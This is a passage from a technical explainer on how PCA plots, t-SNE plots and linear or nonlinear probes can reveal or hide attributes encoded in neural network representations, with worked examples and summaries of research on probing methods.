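The calculations show that a well-encoded attribute can have little variance, and experiments show that training produces such attributes even when the network needs them for its answers. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained the small network mentioned earlier on one easy feature and one hard one. Its input was 32 binary values. The easy feature was one of these values, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The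 remaining values were irrelevant. The two features were statistically independent, and the network had a separate output for reporting each.

The network learned both the easy and the hard feature perfectly, but the easy one explained about ten times as much of the penultimate layer's variance. Each feature had two equally common values, so the easy feature's group means were about three times as far apart as the hard feature's.

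Lampinen and colleagues also tested the network when they kept only the leading principal components of its representation. With two components, its outputs were still perfect for the easy feature, but they were no better than chance for the hard feature until the researchers kept at least four. A plot of the first three components would therefore not have been enough to show the hard feature. Training the network on additional easy features pushed the hard one into even later components. Discarding the leading components damaged the easy feature more than the hard one.

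The hard feature mattered to the network despite its low variance. When the researchers shifted the representations along the line between the hard feature's two group means, the network's answers for that feature reversed, while its answers for the easy feature stayed the same. Reversing the answers took a smaller shift for the hard feature than for the easy one, as one would expect if the hard feature's groups are closer together.

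### Why the hard feature has less variance

Learning order is part of the explanation. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap in variance between the two narrowed but did not close.

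Another part of the explanation is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can determine whether exactly one of two values is 1 by computing "at least one but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different patterns in the intermediate layers, and the variance may be spread over several patterns instead of lying along one direction. The researchers therefore measured how much variance all possible combinations of the hard feature's relevant inputs explained. With this measure, a large gap between the easy and hard features remained when the network learned both together. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more variance than the easy feature.

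Rarer features also tend to explain less variance. In another experiment, features present in 10% of the inputs explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the network's outputs were perfectly accurate for all of them. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the network learns common features earlier because they affect more of its updates. But some of the difference follows from the covariance formula. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a feature present in half of the inputs and 0.09 for one present in a tenth, so with identical distances between group means, the rarer feature would contribute 36% as much variance.

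Lampinen and colleagues found related patterns in transformers trained to report eight features of letter sequences. In the last layer of the encoder, the part that reads the input, none of the eight explained much of the variance. Near the output, simpler features generally explained more than complex ones, and features reported earlier explained more than those reported later. With sentences from an artificial English-like grammar, the identity of a noun explained far more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural. The researchers attribute this difference to the number of possible answers, which would mean that attributes with only two values tend to explain less variance.

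An attribute's variance can't be predicted just from how simple it seems, because the easier feature does not always have more variance. Residual networks, image models in which connections skip over layers, gave more variance to an object's shape than to its colour, even though they learned colour first. Networks without such connections gave more to colour. When the images contained three objects and the labels had only two values, both types gave more variance to colour and texture than to shape. In the small networks with binary inputs, the usual gap also reversed slightly when Adam, a common training algorithm, was combined with moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but only once training had fully converged.

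The experiments used small networks and artificial data, and Lampinen and colleagues warn that the pattern may differ in larger models or with realistic, correlated features. They cite work on a network trained on ordinary photographs that found broadly compatible results. The network in the experiments was also explicitly trained to output both features, unlike the disease detectors in the fairness audits discussed earlier, which are not trained to output a patient's sex. If a feature that a network is trained to output can be missing from the leading components, we should not expect an attribute it was not trained to output to appear there.

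In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues consider whether "bias" is the right word for these differences in variance, since the features do require different computations and the differences affect, for instance, how large a change to the representation is needed to alter the network's answer. They answer that researchers who treat variance as a measure of importance will reach biased conclusions either way. They also reject simply ignoring variance. The small network has only two outputs, each a weighted sum of the penultimate layer, so all but two of that layer's dimensions must be irrelevant to its answers. Giving every direction equal weight would mostly amplify noise.

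### When a PCA plot does show an attribute

An attribute appears in the plot when the groups differ along one of the two directions with the most variance and there are enough points to find that direction. This is likely if the attribute is the main source of variation, like the easy feature in the small network. It can also happen if the attribute is correlated with the main source. If image brightness accounts for most of the variance and one hospital's X-rays are brighter, the plot will separate the hospitals, even if they differ in no other way.

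A clear separation in a PCA plot is good evidence of an encoding. Each axis is a weighted sum of the original numbers, so a classifier that uses the two plotted values is also a classifier on the full representation. If $W$ is the matrix whose two columns are the plotted directions, the separation in the plot satisfies

$$\delta_{\text{plot}}^2 = \Delta^\top W\,(W^\top\Sigma W)^{-1}\,W^\top\Delta \;\le\; \delta^2.$$

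The true separation between two groups in a PCA plot therefore can't exceed their separation in the original space. If the groups are one standard deviation apart in the plot, and there are enough points to rule out chance, δ in the full representation is at least 1 and, under the normal model, the best AUC is at least 0.76. The plot doesn't put an upper limit on δ, which is 6 in the example with three numbers even though the separation in the plot is zero.

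## What can a t-SNE plot hide, and what can it invent?

PCA ranks directions by variance, whereas t-SNE works from the distances between points, to which every dimension of the representation contributes. A t-SNE plot will therefore usually miss an attribute that barely changes those distances. It can also show two groups much further apart than they are in the original space, which a PCA plot can't do.

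### From distances to a picture

Let $h_1, \dots, h_n$ be the representations. For each point $i$, t-SNE gives every other point $j$ an *affinity* that falls with distance:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}.$$

The affinities from point $i$ add up to 1, and $\sigma_i$ sets how quickly they fall with distance. The user chooses a perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the entropy of a point's affinities in bits. A point that divided its affinity equally among 30 others would have a perplexity of 30. The algorithm adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until every point has the chosen perplexity, which makes $\sigma_i$ small in dense regions and large in sparse ones. It then averages the two affinities for each pair and divides by the number of points, $n$, to get $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$.

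In the plane, where point $i$ has position $y_i$, the affinities have a different form:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

The function t-SNE uses to measure similarity in the plot has a heavy tail. At a distance of 3 it has fallen to a tenth of its peak, whereas a normal curve has fallen to about a hundredth. The heavy tail lets moderately similar points sit well apart, which helps because a plane has far less room than a high-dimensional space.

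Finally, t-SNE moves the points in small steps to reduce the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of affinities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

Placing near neighbours far apart adds far more to this sum than placing distant points close together. Each optimisation step combines an attraction between neighbours with a repulsion between all pairs. Implementations usually multiply the attraction by a constant, often 12, for the first few hundred steps. This phase, *early exaggeration*, pulls the points into tight clumps before they spread out again. The sum has many local minima, so the final layout also depends on where the points start.

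Unlike t-SNE, UMAP measures each distance relative to the distance to the nearest neighbour, does not normalise its affinities over all pairs, and minimises a cross-entropy instead of the KL divergence.

### Why a small shift barely changes the neighbours

In the 768-dimensional example, where δ is 1.39 and each group has 1,000 points, only about 52% of a point's 15 nearest neighbours share its label, because its distances to the two groups differ little compared with their spread. From a typical point, the squared distances to the rest of its own group have a standard deviation of about √(6 × 768) = 68. The squared distances to the other group are larger on average by only δ² = 1.9, or 0.028 standard deviations.

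The 15 nearest neighbours are the closest 0.75% of the points. If the squared distances follow a normal distribution, the cut-off for being among them is 2.43 standard deviations below the mean. At that depth, shifting a group outwards by a small amount ε, in standard deviations, divides its number of points below the cut-off by about $e^{2.8\varepsilon}$, where 2.8 is φ(2.43)/Φ(−2.43). The share of neighbours from the point's own group is therefore about

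$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2.8\times 0.028}} \approx 0.52.$$

This estimate is approximate because the distances are not exactly normal and the shift differs from point to point. It implies that an average point has 7.8 neighbours with its own label, compared with the 7.5 expected by chance. t-SNE weights neighbours by affinity instead of counting them, but a similar calculation with a perplexity of 30 also gives a same-label share of 52%. Points are therefore attracted almost equally to both groups, which gives t-SNE little basis for separating them.

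Even with 100,000 points per group, the share of same-label neighbours rises only to about 53%, whereas PCA starts to find the direction in this example with about 3,300 points in total. Strengthening the encoding helps more than adding data, but even a δ of 2.9, with an AUC of 0.98, raises the share only to about 58%.

Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, give an example where t-SNE shows one attribute and hides another. They drew 1,000 points from the surface of a sphere in 20 dimensions, keeping only those whose first coordinate was above 0.74 or below −0.74. t-SNE displayed the two caps of the sphere as separate clusters. When they coloured the points by their second coordinate, the colours were mixed within each cluster. The second coordinate accounts for only about 2% of the variance, but a linear probe could read it exactly because it is one of the 20 numbers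 in the vector.

### When clusters are guaranteed to appear

Theoretical guarantees for t-SNE cover groups that are much further apart. *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) studies early exaggeration on data where any two points in the same cluster have an affinity above a certain minimum. It proves that each cluster shrinks exponentially in the plane, down to a size that depends on how well separated the clusters were in the data. Two clusters could in principle shrink onto the same spot, though the paper argues that this is extremely unlikely from a random start.

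*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) closed this gap by also tracking the cluster centres. Its theorem requires squared distances within a cluster to be nearly equal, and those between clusters to be larger by a sufficient factor. For normal groups with a variance of 1 in every direction, the means must be about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In 768 dimensions that is a δ of 5.3, at which the best classifier is right 99.6% of the time, so the guarantee does not cover the encodings that are hard to see.

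Arora and colleagues also found a case where t-SNE can show an encoding that δ misses entirely. If two equally common, normally distributed groups have the same mean, but one has a standard deviation 1.5 to 10 times the other's, t-SNE gathers most of the tighter group into a visible cluster.

The guarantees apply to the layout at the end of early exaggeration, and Arora and colleagues assume a much larger multiplier than the usual 12. In Li and Mossel's experiments, the layout changed considerably in the later steps.

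Real data often fails the conditions too. Yang, Chen and Corander checked them on several datasets in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021). In a standard collection of handwritten digits, 48% of the pairs within clusters fell below Linderman and Steinerberger's minimum affinity. Arora and colleagues' separation condition failed on every dataset Yang's team checked. But the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so t-SNE can still separate clusters when they fail. It separated the digit images that Linderman and Steinerberger had used as an example well, even though Yang's team found violations there too.

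### Clusters that t-SNE fails to show

Yang and colleagues also found five datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE did not show. They judged the clusters clear because, when the points were sorted by cluster, the high values in the affinity matrix formed blocks along the diagonal. The datasets included 58,000 sensor readings from space shuttles and a million cells measured by flow cytometry. t-SNE drew three of the five datasets as a diamond filled with many small fragments, and the other two as something close to a single ball.

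Changing the perplexity from 10 to 150 did not help on the three smallest datasets. Two other optimisation algorithms usually reached a lower KL divergence, but the plots still lacked the main clusters. Stochastic Cluster Embedding, a different method, showed the clusters clearly in layouts with a higher KL divergence. So on these datasets, minimising KL divergence, which is t-SNE's own criterion, does not produce the layout that best shows the clusters. The cluster labels were assigned by hand, which leaves some room for disagreement about what t-SNE should have shown. Still, the clusters were present as blocks in the affinities to which t-SNE fits its layout, so they were lost at the drawing stage.

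Adding a single point can also hide clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, drew 400 points from two normally distributed groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clean clusters. After they added one point at the mean of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot barely changed.

Adding one point at the centre of a high-dimensional cloud can hide its groups in a t-SNE plot, because the centre is closer to most points than they are to each other. If the data has 2,000 dimensions, each with a variance of 1, the squared distance between two points in the same group is about 4,000, but the squared distance from each point to the centre is only about 2,000. The added point becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point and takes up much of their affinity, leaving too little to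 hold each group together. One extra example among 401 would hardly affect a linear probe.

Bergam and colleagues found the same effect in vectors that RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, had computed for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 artificial points between the clusters halved the topics' silhouette score in the t-SNE plot. UMAP was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single added point, but adding several could substantially change the shape of its clusters.

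t-SNE can also hide rare groups, because it pulls distant points inwards. Each point's affinities to the others sum to 1, however far away its neighbours are, so some attraction always pulls an outlier towards the rest. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions that included 50 frauds, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the legitimate transactions, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate.

### Clusters that look stronger than they are

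Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance does not change a t-SNE plot at all. In the formula for the affinities,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2 + C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right) = e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right),$$

and the extra factor appears in both the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Multiplying every distance by a constant changes nothing either, because each $\sigma_i$ grows in proportion.

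Suppose the squared distance is 1 between any two points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different clusters. The silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives distances of 10.05 and 10.44 and lowers the score to 0.04, but it does not change the affinities that t-SNE uses. Bergam and colleagues used this property to prove that a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

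A t-SNE plot can hide how strongly data are clustered. One demonstration used a dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers that summarise its gene activity. Researchers shrank the differences between squared distances and added a constant, creating an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters by silhouette score. This preserved the order of the distances, so every cell kept the same nearest neighbours. The two t-SNE plots were almost indistinguishable. The UMAP plots were also similar, though the clusters moved relative to one another.

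The same paper proves that two nearly identical datasets can give completely different plots. If all points are nearly the same distance apart, tiny differences decide the affinities. Changing the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by no more than 1% produced a series of strikingly different layouts. This matters for real representations because distances in high dimensions tend to be similar. The common practice of reducing the data with PCA before running t-SNE breaks the exact invariance, but in the paper's tests, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar plots.

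These results concern distances, and we can infer less from them about whether a representation encodes an attribute. One way to add $C$ to every squared distance is to give each point its own extra coordinate, equal to √(C/2) for that point and 0 for all the others. The original coordinates are still in the vector, so a probe that uses only those can decode the attribute as well as before. The silhouette score falls almost to zero, but the statistical dependence between the representation and the attribute is intact. In this construction, the clusters do differ, but t-SNE exaggerates the distance between them.

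Since t-SNE does not use the labels, any false clusters it produces would contain a random mix of colours if the representations did not encode the attribute. Clear separation of the colours is therefore evidence of an encoding, provided the researcher did not pick the plot from many attempts and the points are independent. Several X-rays from one patient could form a small single-coloured clump for reasons unrelated to sex. Unlike a PCA plot, a t-SNE plot gives no lower limit on δ, because distances in the plane have no fixed relation to distances in the original space.

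### Neighbourhoods that do not fit in a plane

Some errors would affect any method that draws points in a plane. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) represent the data as a graph that connects neighbours, and study how many dimensions a layout needs to keep neighbours close and other points further away. Suppose one point has 100 neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other. In a plane, at most five points can lie within a given distance of a centre while staying more than that distance apart, so the layout must misplace most of the 100. The point that Bergam and colleagues added at the centre of their data is in roughly this situation.

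Snoeck and colleagues prove that, for almost all graphs, the number of dimensions needed grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of points, even if the layout lets the two kinds of distance overlap somewhat. In Euclidean space with no overlap, most graphs on $n$ points need about $n/15$ dimensions, or 67 for 1,000 points. This difficulty can remain even when the points form clear clusters.

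The restriction to "almost all graphs" matters here because a typical graph in this sense connects each pair of points as if by a coin toss, which is quite unlike a network of nearest neighbours. Graphs where every point has the same small number of neighbours are much easier to lay out, although most of them still need more dimensions as the data grows. Chains and rings fit in a plane. The theorem is compatible with Arora and colleagues' guarantee because it concerns individual neighbours, and a plot can show the right clusters while still putting many points next to the wrong neighbours.

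### The dispute over t-SNE and UMAP

Researchers disagree about how much these errors matter in practice. According to Bergam and colleagues' summary, Chari and Pachter (2023) consider both t-SNE and UMAP unreliable for exploring data. They found high distortion and frequent errors in both neighbourhoods and clusters in single-cell genomics, where such plots are standard.

Defenders of t-SNE attribute many bad plots to bad settings. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, recommend starting from a PCA layout instead of random positions, taking larger steps, and combining affinities from small and large neighbourhoods. Linderman and Steinerberger provide good evidence that the starting positions matter. When they ran t-SNE with default settings on points along a straight line, the random start left the line tangled, and later steps could not untangle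 it. A much stronger early exaggeration with smaller steps recovered the line.

Perplexity is harder to choose. The inventors of t-SNE suggested values between 5 and 50, whereas Arora and colleagues argue that a sensible value is roughly the size of the clusters one expects. That advice is hard to follow when the plot is meant to show whether there are any clusters. The failures Yang and colleagues reported also persisted over a wide range of perplexities.

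t-SNE ignores a constant added to every squared distance, which can also be useful when an analyst is looking for candidate clusters to check by other means. Independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, which t-SNE discards. When Bergam and colleagues plotted two normally distributed groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the number of dimensions rose, but t-SNE still showed both groups.

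Better settings would barely help t-SNE show a weak encoding such as the 768-dimensional example. Under the approximation used earlier, with 1,000 points per group, 51% to 52% of a point's affinity is with its own group at any perplexity from 5 to 500. Starting from a PCA layout could place the two groups on different sides of the plot, but only if the attribute was already visible in the PCA plot.

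## How does a probe find what a plot does not show?

A probe is trained on the attribute's labels, which PCA and t-SNE do not use. It can therefore put weight on any direction that helps predict the labels, even if that direction accounts for little of the variance.

### The procedure

Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, probed three image networks for the age, race and gender of people in photographs. The networks had learned to classify images from ImageNet, a large image collection whose categories include none of these attributes. Krug and Stober froze the networks' weights so that training a probe could not alter the representations, then recorded the output of several layers for labelled faces from the FairFace dataset. They drew up to 128 faces from each of 126 combinations of race, age group and gender.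 They used 90% of these faces to train a linear probe for each layer and the other 10% to test it.

Even a linear probe can have too many weights for the data. A probe for 126 groups on the full output of one layer would have needed 101 million weights, with fewer than 15,000 faces to fit them. Krug and Stober therefore reduced the resolution of each layer's output and penalised large weights. In their illustrative example, the probes still did far better on the training faces than on the held-out ones. Anyone who tries several layers or settings and reports the best score also needs a third set of cases for the final test, because the best score is partly luck.

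Reducing the vectors' dimensions with PCA before training a probe is risky because it can discard the same directions that a PCA plot leaves out. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) built pairs of artificial representations that shared eight dimensions of meaningful content, and transferred probes from one to the other. As they added 56 dimensions of unrelated variation, the probes' accuracy after transfer fell from 99.6% to 57% when the two representations were matched through their leading principal components, but stayed at 99% when they were matched through the directions that the probes used.

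### Adding up 1,024 small shifts

Suppose a representation has 1,024 uncorrelated numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and a researcher has 3,000 labelled cases, half from each group. The separation δ is 1.2, spread evenly, so the group means differ by 1.2/√1024 = 0.0375 on each number. Each number alone has an AUC of 0.51, and the attribute accounts for 0.035% of the total variance. The best possible AUC using all the numbers together is Φ(1.2/√2) = 0.80. The leading principal component is uninformative because δ²/4 is 0.36, which is below the spiked covariance model's threshold of 0.58.

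The simplest probe subtracts one group's average vector from the other's and uses the result as its weights. With $n$ cases in two equal groups, the difference between the sample means is

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + e, \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{4}{n} I\right),$$

where Δ is the true difference and $e$ is the estimation error. On each number the error has a standard deviation of √(4/3000) = 0.0365, almost as large as the shift itself. About 15% of the weights will even have the wrong sign.

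The squared length of Δ is δ² = 1.44. The squared length of the error is about 4d/n = 1.37, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In so many dimensions, the error is almost at right angles to Δ, so the two squared lengths add up, and the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is

$$\cos^2\theta \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + 4d/n} = \frac{1.44}{1.44+1.37} = 0.51.$$

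As with PCA, the separation along the estimated direction is δ cos θ = 1.2 × 0.72 = 0.86. On new cases, the probe has an AUC of Φ(0.86/√2) = 0.73. This is 0.07 lower than it would be if the direction were known instead of estimated from 3,000 cases.

The same formula, together with the one for PCA in the spiked model, shows how both methods improve with more data:

| Cases | AUC of the first principal component | AUC of the difference-of-means probe |
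|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 30,000 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The attribute shifts half the points one way and half the other. Without labels, these shifts cancel in the overall average and affect only the variance. Labels let a researcher average each group separately, which preserves the shift while reducing the noise. The probe can therefore learn something however small the shift is.

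This example also shows why the score must come from held-out cases. On its 3,000 training cases, the probe would have an AUC of about 0.88, higher than any classifier can achieve on new cases. If the representation did not encode the attribute at all, the probe would still fit the chance difference between the two sample means, so its AUC would be about 0.80 on the training cases but 0.5 on new ones.

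### What different probes can find

The difference of means ignores how much each number varies within the groups. That did no harm above, but it does in the earlier example with three numbers, where the first has a variance of 100 and does not depend on the attribute, and the third has a separation of 6. With 1,500 cases per group, the estimated difference on the first number is typically off by about 0.37, while the true difference on the third is 0.6. Because the first number varies so much, an error of this size is enough to hide the signal from the third, and the AUC falls to about 0.53, even though the best possible is above 0.9999.

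Logistic regression solves this problem by fitting all the weights together, choosing those that make the observed labels most probable. In the normal model with enough data, the weights approach $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, the best possible direction, which gives little weight to numbers that vary a lot for other reasons. When cases are scarce, errors in learning the correlations reduce the separation. Fisher's linear discriminant, a related method, estimates Σ explicitly, which in the 1,024-dimensional example multiplies the separation by a further √(1 − d/n) = 0.81 and lowers the AUC from 0.73 to 0.69.

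Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to logistic regression to limit overfitting. A strong penalty pushes the weights towards the difference of means. It can also make the probe miss a low-variance encoding, because reading a small signal takes a large weight. Kutluozen and colleagues saw this with an untrained DINOv3 model, whose features have low variance. A linear probe with a fixed penalty explained 33% of the variance in the objects' positions. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, which compares settings on cases left out of training, the probe explained 66%.

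If the group means are equal, the best weights for logistic regression are all zero, whatever else differs between the groups. Lee and Kondor embedded two binary features in 64 dimensions, in the same arrangement as the four coloured clusters described earlier, and trained probes to predict whether the features were equal. A linear probe was right 50.1% of the time. A quadratic probe, which also weights the square of each coordinate and the product of each pair, was always right.

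Classifying a case by a vote among its nearest labelled neighbours also works on the four clusters, because it assumes nothing about the shape of the groups. It struggles with many small shifts for the same reason t-SNE does. In the 1,024-dimensional example, about 51% of a point's 15 nearest neighbours share its label, and the vote has an AUC of about 0.56.

A small neural network can learn both shifts and curved boundaries, but it has many more weights to fit. With 1,024 inputs and 100 hidden units, it has about 102,600, compared with 1,025 for a linear probe. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compared probes on pretrained vision models. When training covered 93% of the possible combinations of attributes, using a neural network instead of a linear probe raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.92 on a ResNet-50 trained with the DINO method, but only from 0.79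 to 0.82 on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On the ImageNet model, the neural network did slightly worse than the linear probe when training covered just 25% of the combinations.

| Probe | Finds | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | many small shifts, even with fairly few cases | shifts in low-variance directions; groups with equal means |
| Logistic regression | shifts in any direction, including those with little variance | groups with equal means; very small shifts if cases are scarce |
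| Nearest neighbours | groups of any shape that occupy different regions | small shifts spread over many dimensions |
| Small neural network | shifts, curved boundaries and combinations of features | patterns too complex to learn from the available cases |

A more flexible probe does not always detect an attribute better. Whether a verb agrees with its subject depends on the number of both words, so a linear probe, which adds up separate evidence about each word, has trouble detecting agreement. Lee and Kondor tested probes for agreement on three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, using 60 scores from simpler probes as inputs. The linear probe had an AUC between 0.73 and 0.76. A full quadratic probe reached 0.82 to 0.87, while one restricted to linear terms plus a single product of two weighted sums reached 0.90 to 0.96. The full quadratic probe was overfitting, since it scored at least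 0.995 on its training data.

Lee and Kondor also give a theoretical reason for using linear and polynomial probes. If two networks end in linear layers and always produce the same outputs, then under mild conditions their last representations can differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A family of probes should find the same attributes in both. They prove that only polynomials up to some degree meet this requirement among families that have a fixed, finite number of weights and whose probes can be added and scaled. Nearest neighbours and the difference of means do not meet it, because rescaling one coordinate changes their predictions.

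### A feature that a plot revealed and a linear probe missed

A training puzzle in AI safety uses a small text classifier that predicts eight properties of a sentence, such as whether it asks a question or mentions food. All eight outputs are more than 95% accurate. Linear probes on a 64-dimensional hidden layer have an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties, but only 0.49 for whether the text mentions a country. A small neural network on the same 64 numbers has an AUC of 0.99 for country.

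In a PCA plot coloured by country, no line separates the colours, but sentences that mention a country lie closer to the centre, which is a clue to how the layer stores the attribute. A quadratic boundary fitted to the two plotted coordinates has an AUC of 0.86, and one fitted to the first eight components has an AUC of 0.97.

Distance from the centre, measured by the length of the vector, gives an AUC of only 0.79 on its own, because distance matters much more along one direction than along the others. The linear probe for food uses that direction. A positive value along it indicates food, and a value near zero, positive or negative, indicates a country. Squaring the value gives an AUC of 0.98 for country. The two properties are almost perfectly independent in the data, so the probe for country isn't just detecting food.

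The puzzle shows that a network can store a feature in this way, but not how common such encodings are in larger models. It also suggests using coloured plots alongside linear probes, since a quadratic probe is worth trying if one colour is more spread out than the other. A quadratic probe would need weights for 2,080 squares and products on all 64 coordinates, and for 524,800 on 1,024 coordinates. Using only the first eight principal components reduces the number to 36, but this works only if the relevant direction has enough variance to appear among them.

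### Usable information

AUC and accuracy measure how well one trained probe does. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity for a whole family of classifiers $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear ones. The *usable information* is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to a) = H_{\mathcal V}(a) - H_{\mathcal V}(a \mid h), \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(a \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[h](a)\right].$$

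The second expression is the average log loss of the best classifier in the family, where $f[h](a)$ is the probability it assigns to the correct label. The term $H_{\mathcal V}(a)$ is the loss without access to the vector, which is 1 bit for two equally common labels. In the 1,024-dimensional example, the best linear classifier gains 0.22 bits per case. The difference-of-means probe trained on 3,000 cases gains about 0.12 bits if its scores are converted into accurate probabilities.

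If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible classifier, usable information equals mutual information. With a restricted family it can be much lower. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with a topic label as the original text, but almost no usable information for ordinary language-processing models. Decrypting the message raises the usable information without adding mutual information. Similarly, a network's later layers can make an attribute easier to decode than it was from the pixels.

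Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size, and is larger for more complex families. A low estimate for linear classifiers can therefore support a claim about all linear classifiers, but not about other classifiers. For the four clusters, usable information is zero for the linear family and one bit for the quadratic family.

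### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even though one needs far more examples. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. In their setup, a sender has the representations and labels, and a receiver has only the representations. The *description length* is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels, including the bits needed to convey the probe.

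Their *online code* does this without sending any weights. The sender transmits a small first block of labels at full cost. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at cases $t_1, \dots, t_S$, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(a_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

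where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after block $i$. A probe that learns quickly compresses most of the data well. Voita and Titov's other method, the *variational code*, charges for the weights directly, and the two gave similar results.

In the 1,024-dimensional example, sending 3,000 labels without a probe takes 3,000 bits. If the receiver already knew the best direction, it would take about 2,340 bits. If the sender and receiver had to learn the direction, retraining after every label, it would take about 2,770 bits, so learning the direction cancels about two-thirds of the possible reduction.

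Voita and Titov tested the method on parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model. Probes on its first and second layers were 97.5% and 97.3% accurate, but the labels took 96,000 bits to transmit with the first layer and 115,000 with the second. The measure also distinguished real labels from arbitrary ones. When they gave each word a random tag that it kept throughout the text, a probe on ELMo's input layer was 96.3% accurate on the random tags and 93.7% on the real parts of speech, but the random tags took 302,000 bits and the real ones 173,000.

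Researchers still use the method. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to a time-series model, on the expectation that a good probe will compress real labels but not random ones.

### Should a probe be simple or strong?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue for simple probes. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and a small neural network with 97.3%. When they replaced the real labels with a random tag for each word, the linear probe reached 71% and the neural network 93%. The neural network was much better at memorising arbitrary tags, so its high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. They add that if a representation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe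 with enough data can learn any task from it.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the strongest probe available. They treat probing as estimating mutual information, and any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

$$I(a;h) \ge H(a) - H_q(a \mid h),$$

where $H_q$ is the probe's expected log loss on new cases. The gap is the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's, so a better probe always gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the attribute.

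Pimentel and colleagues also identify a problem with their own position. If a language model gives every sentence a different set of vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information as the sentence, so measuring mutual information reveals nothing about what the model has learned. They conclude that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Usable information and description length are two attempts at such a definition.

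The two sides may disagree less in practice than they appear to. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, found that the two sides' methods for choosing a probe have the same errors apart from irrelevant terms, and that the methods largely agree on real data. Zhu and Rudzicz still defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learns the task.

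Recent work mostly keeps this distinction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports the argument that a probe's accuracy should be interpreted alongside its complexity. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) prefers linear probes for the same reason as Hewitt and Liang, and notes that neural network probes raised accuracy without changing which model did better or how accuracy varied across layers.

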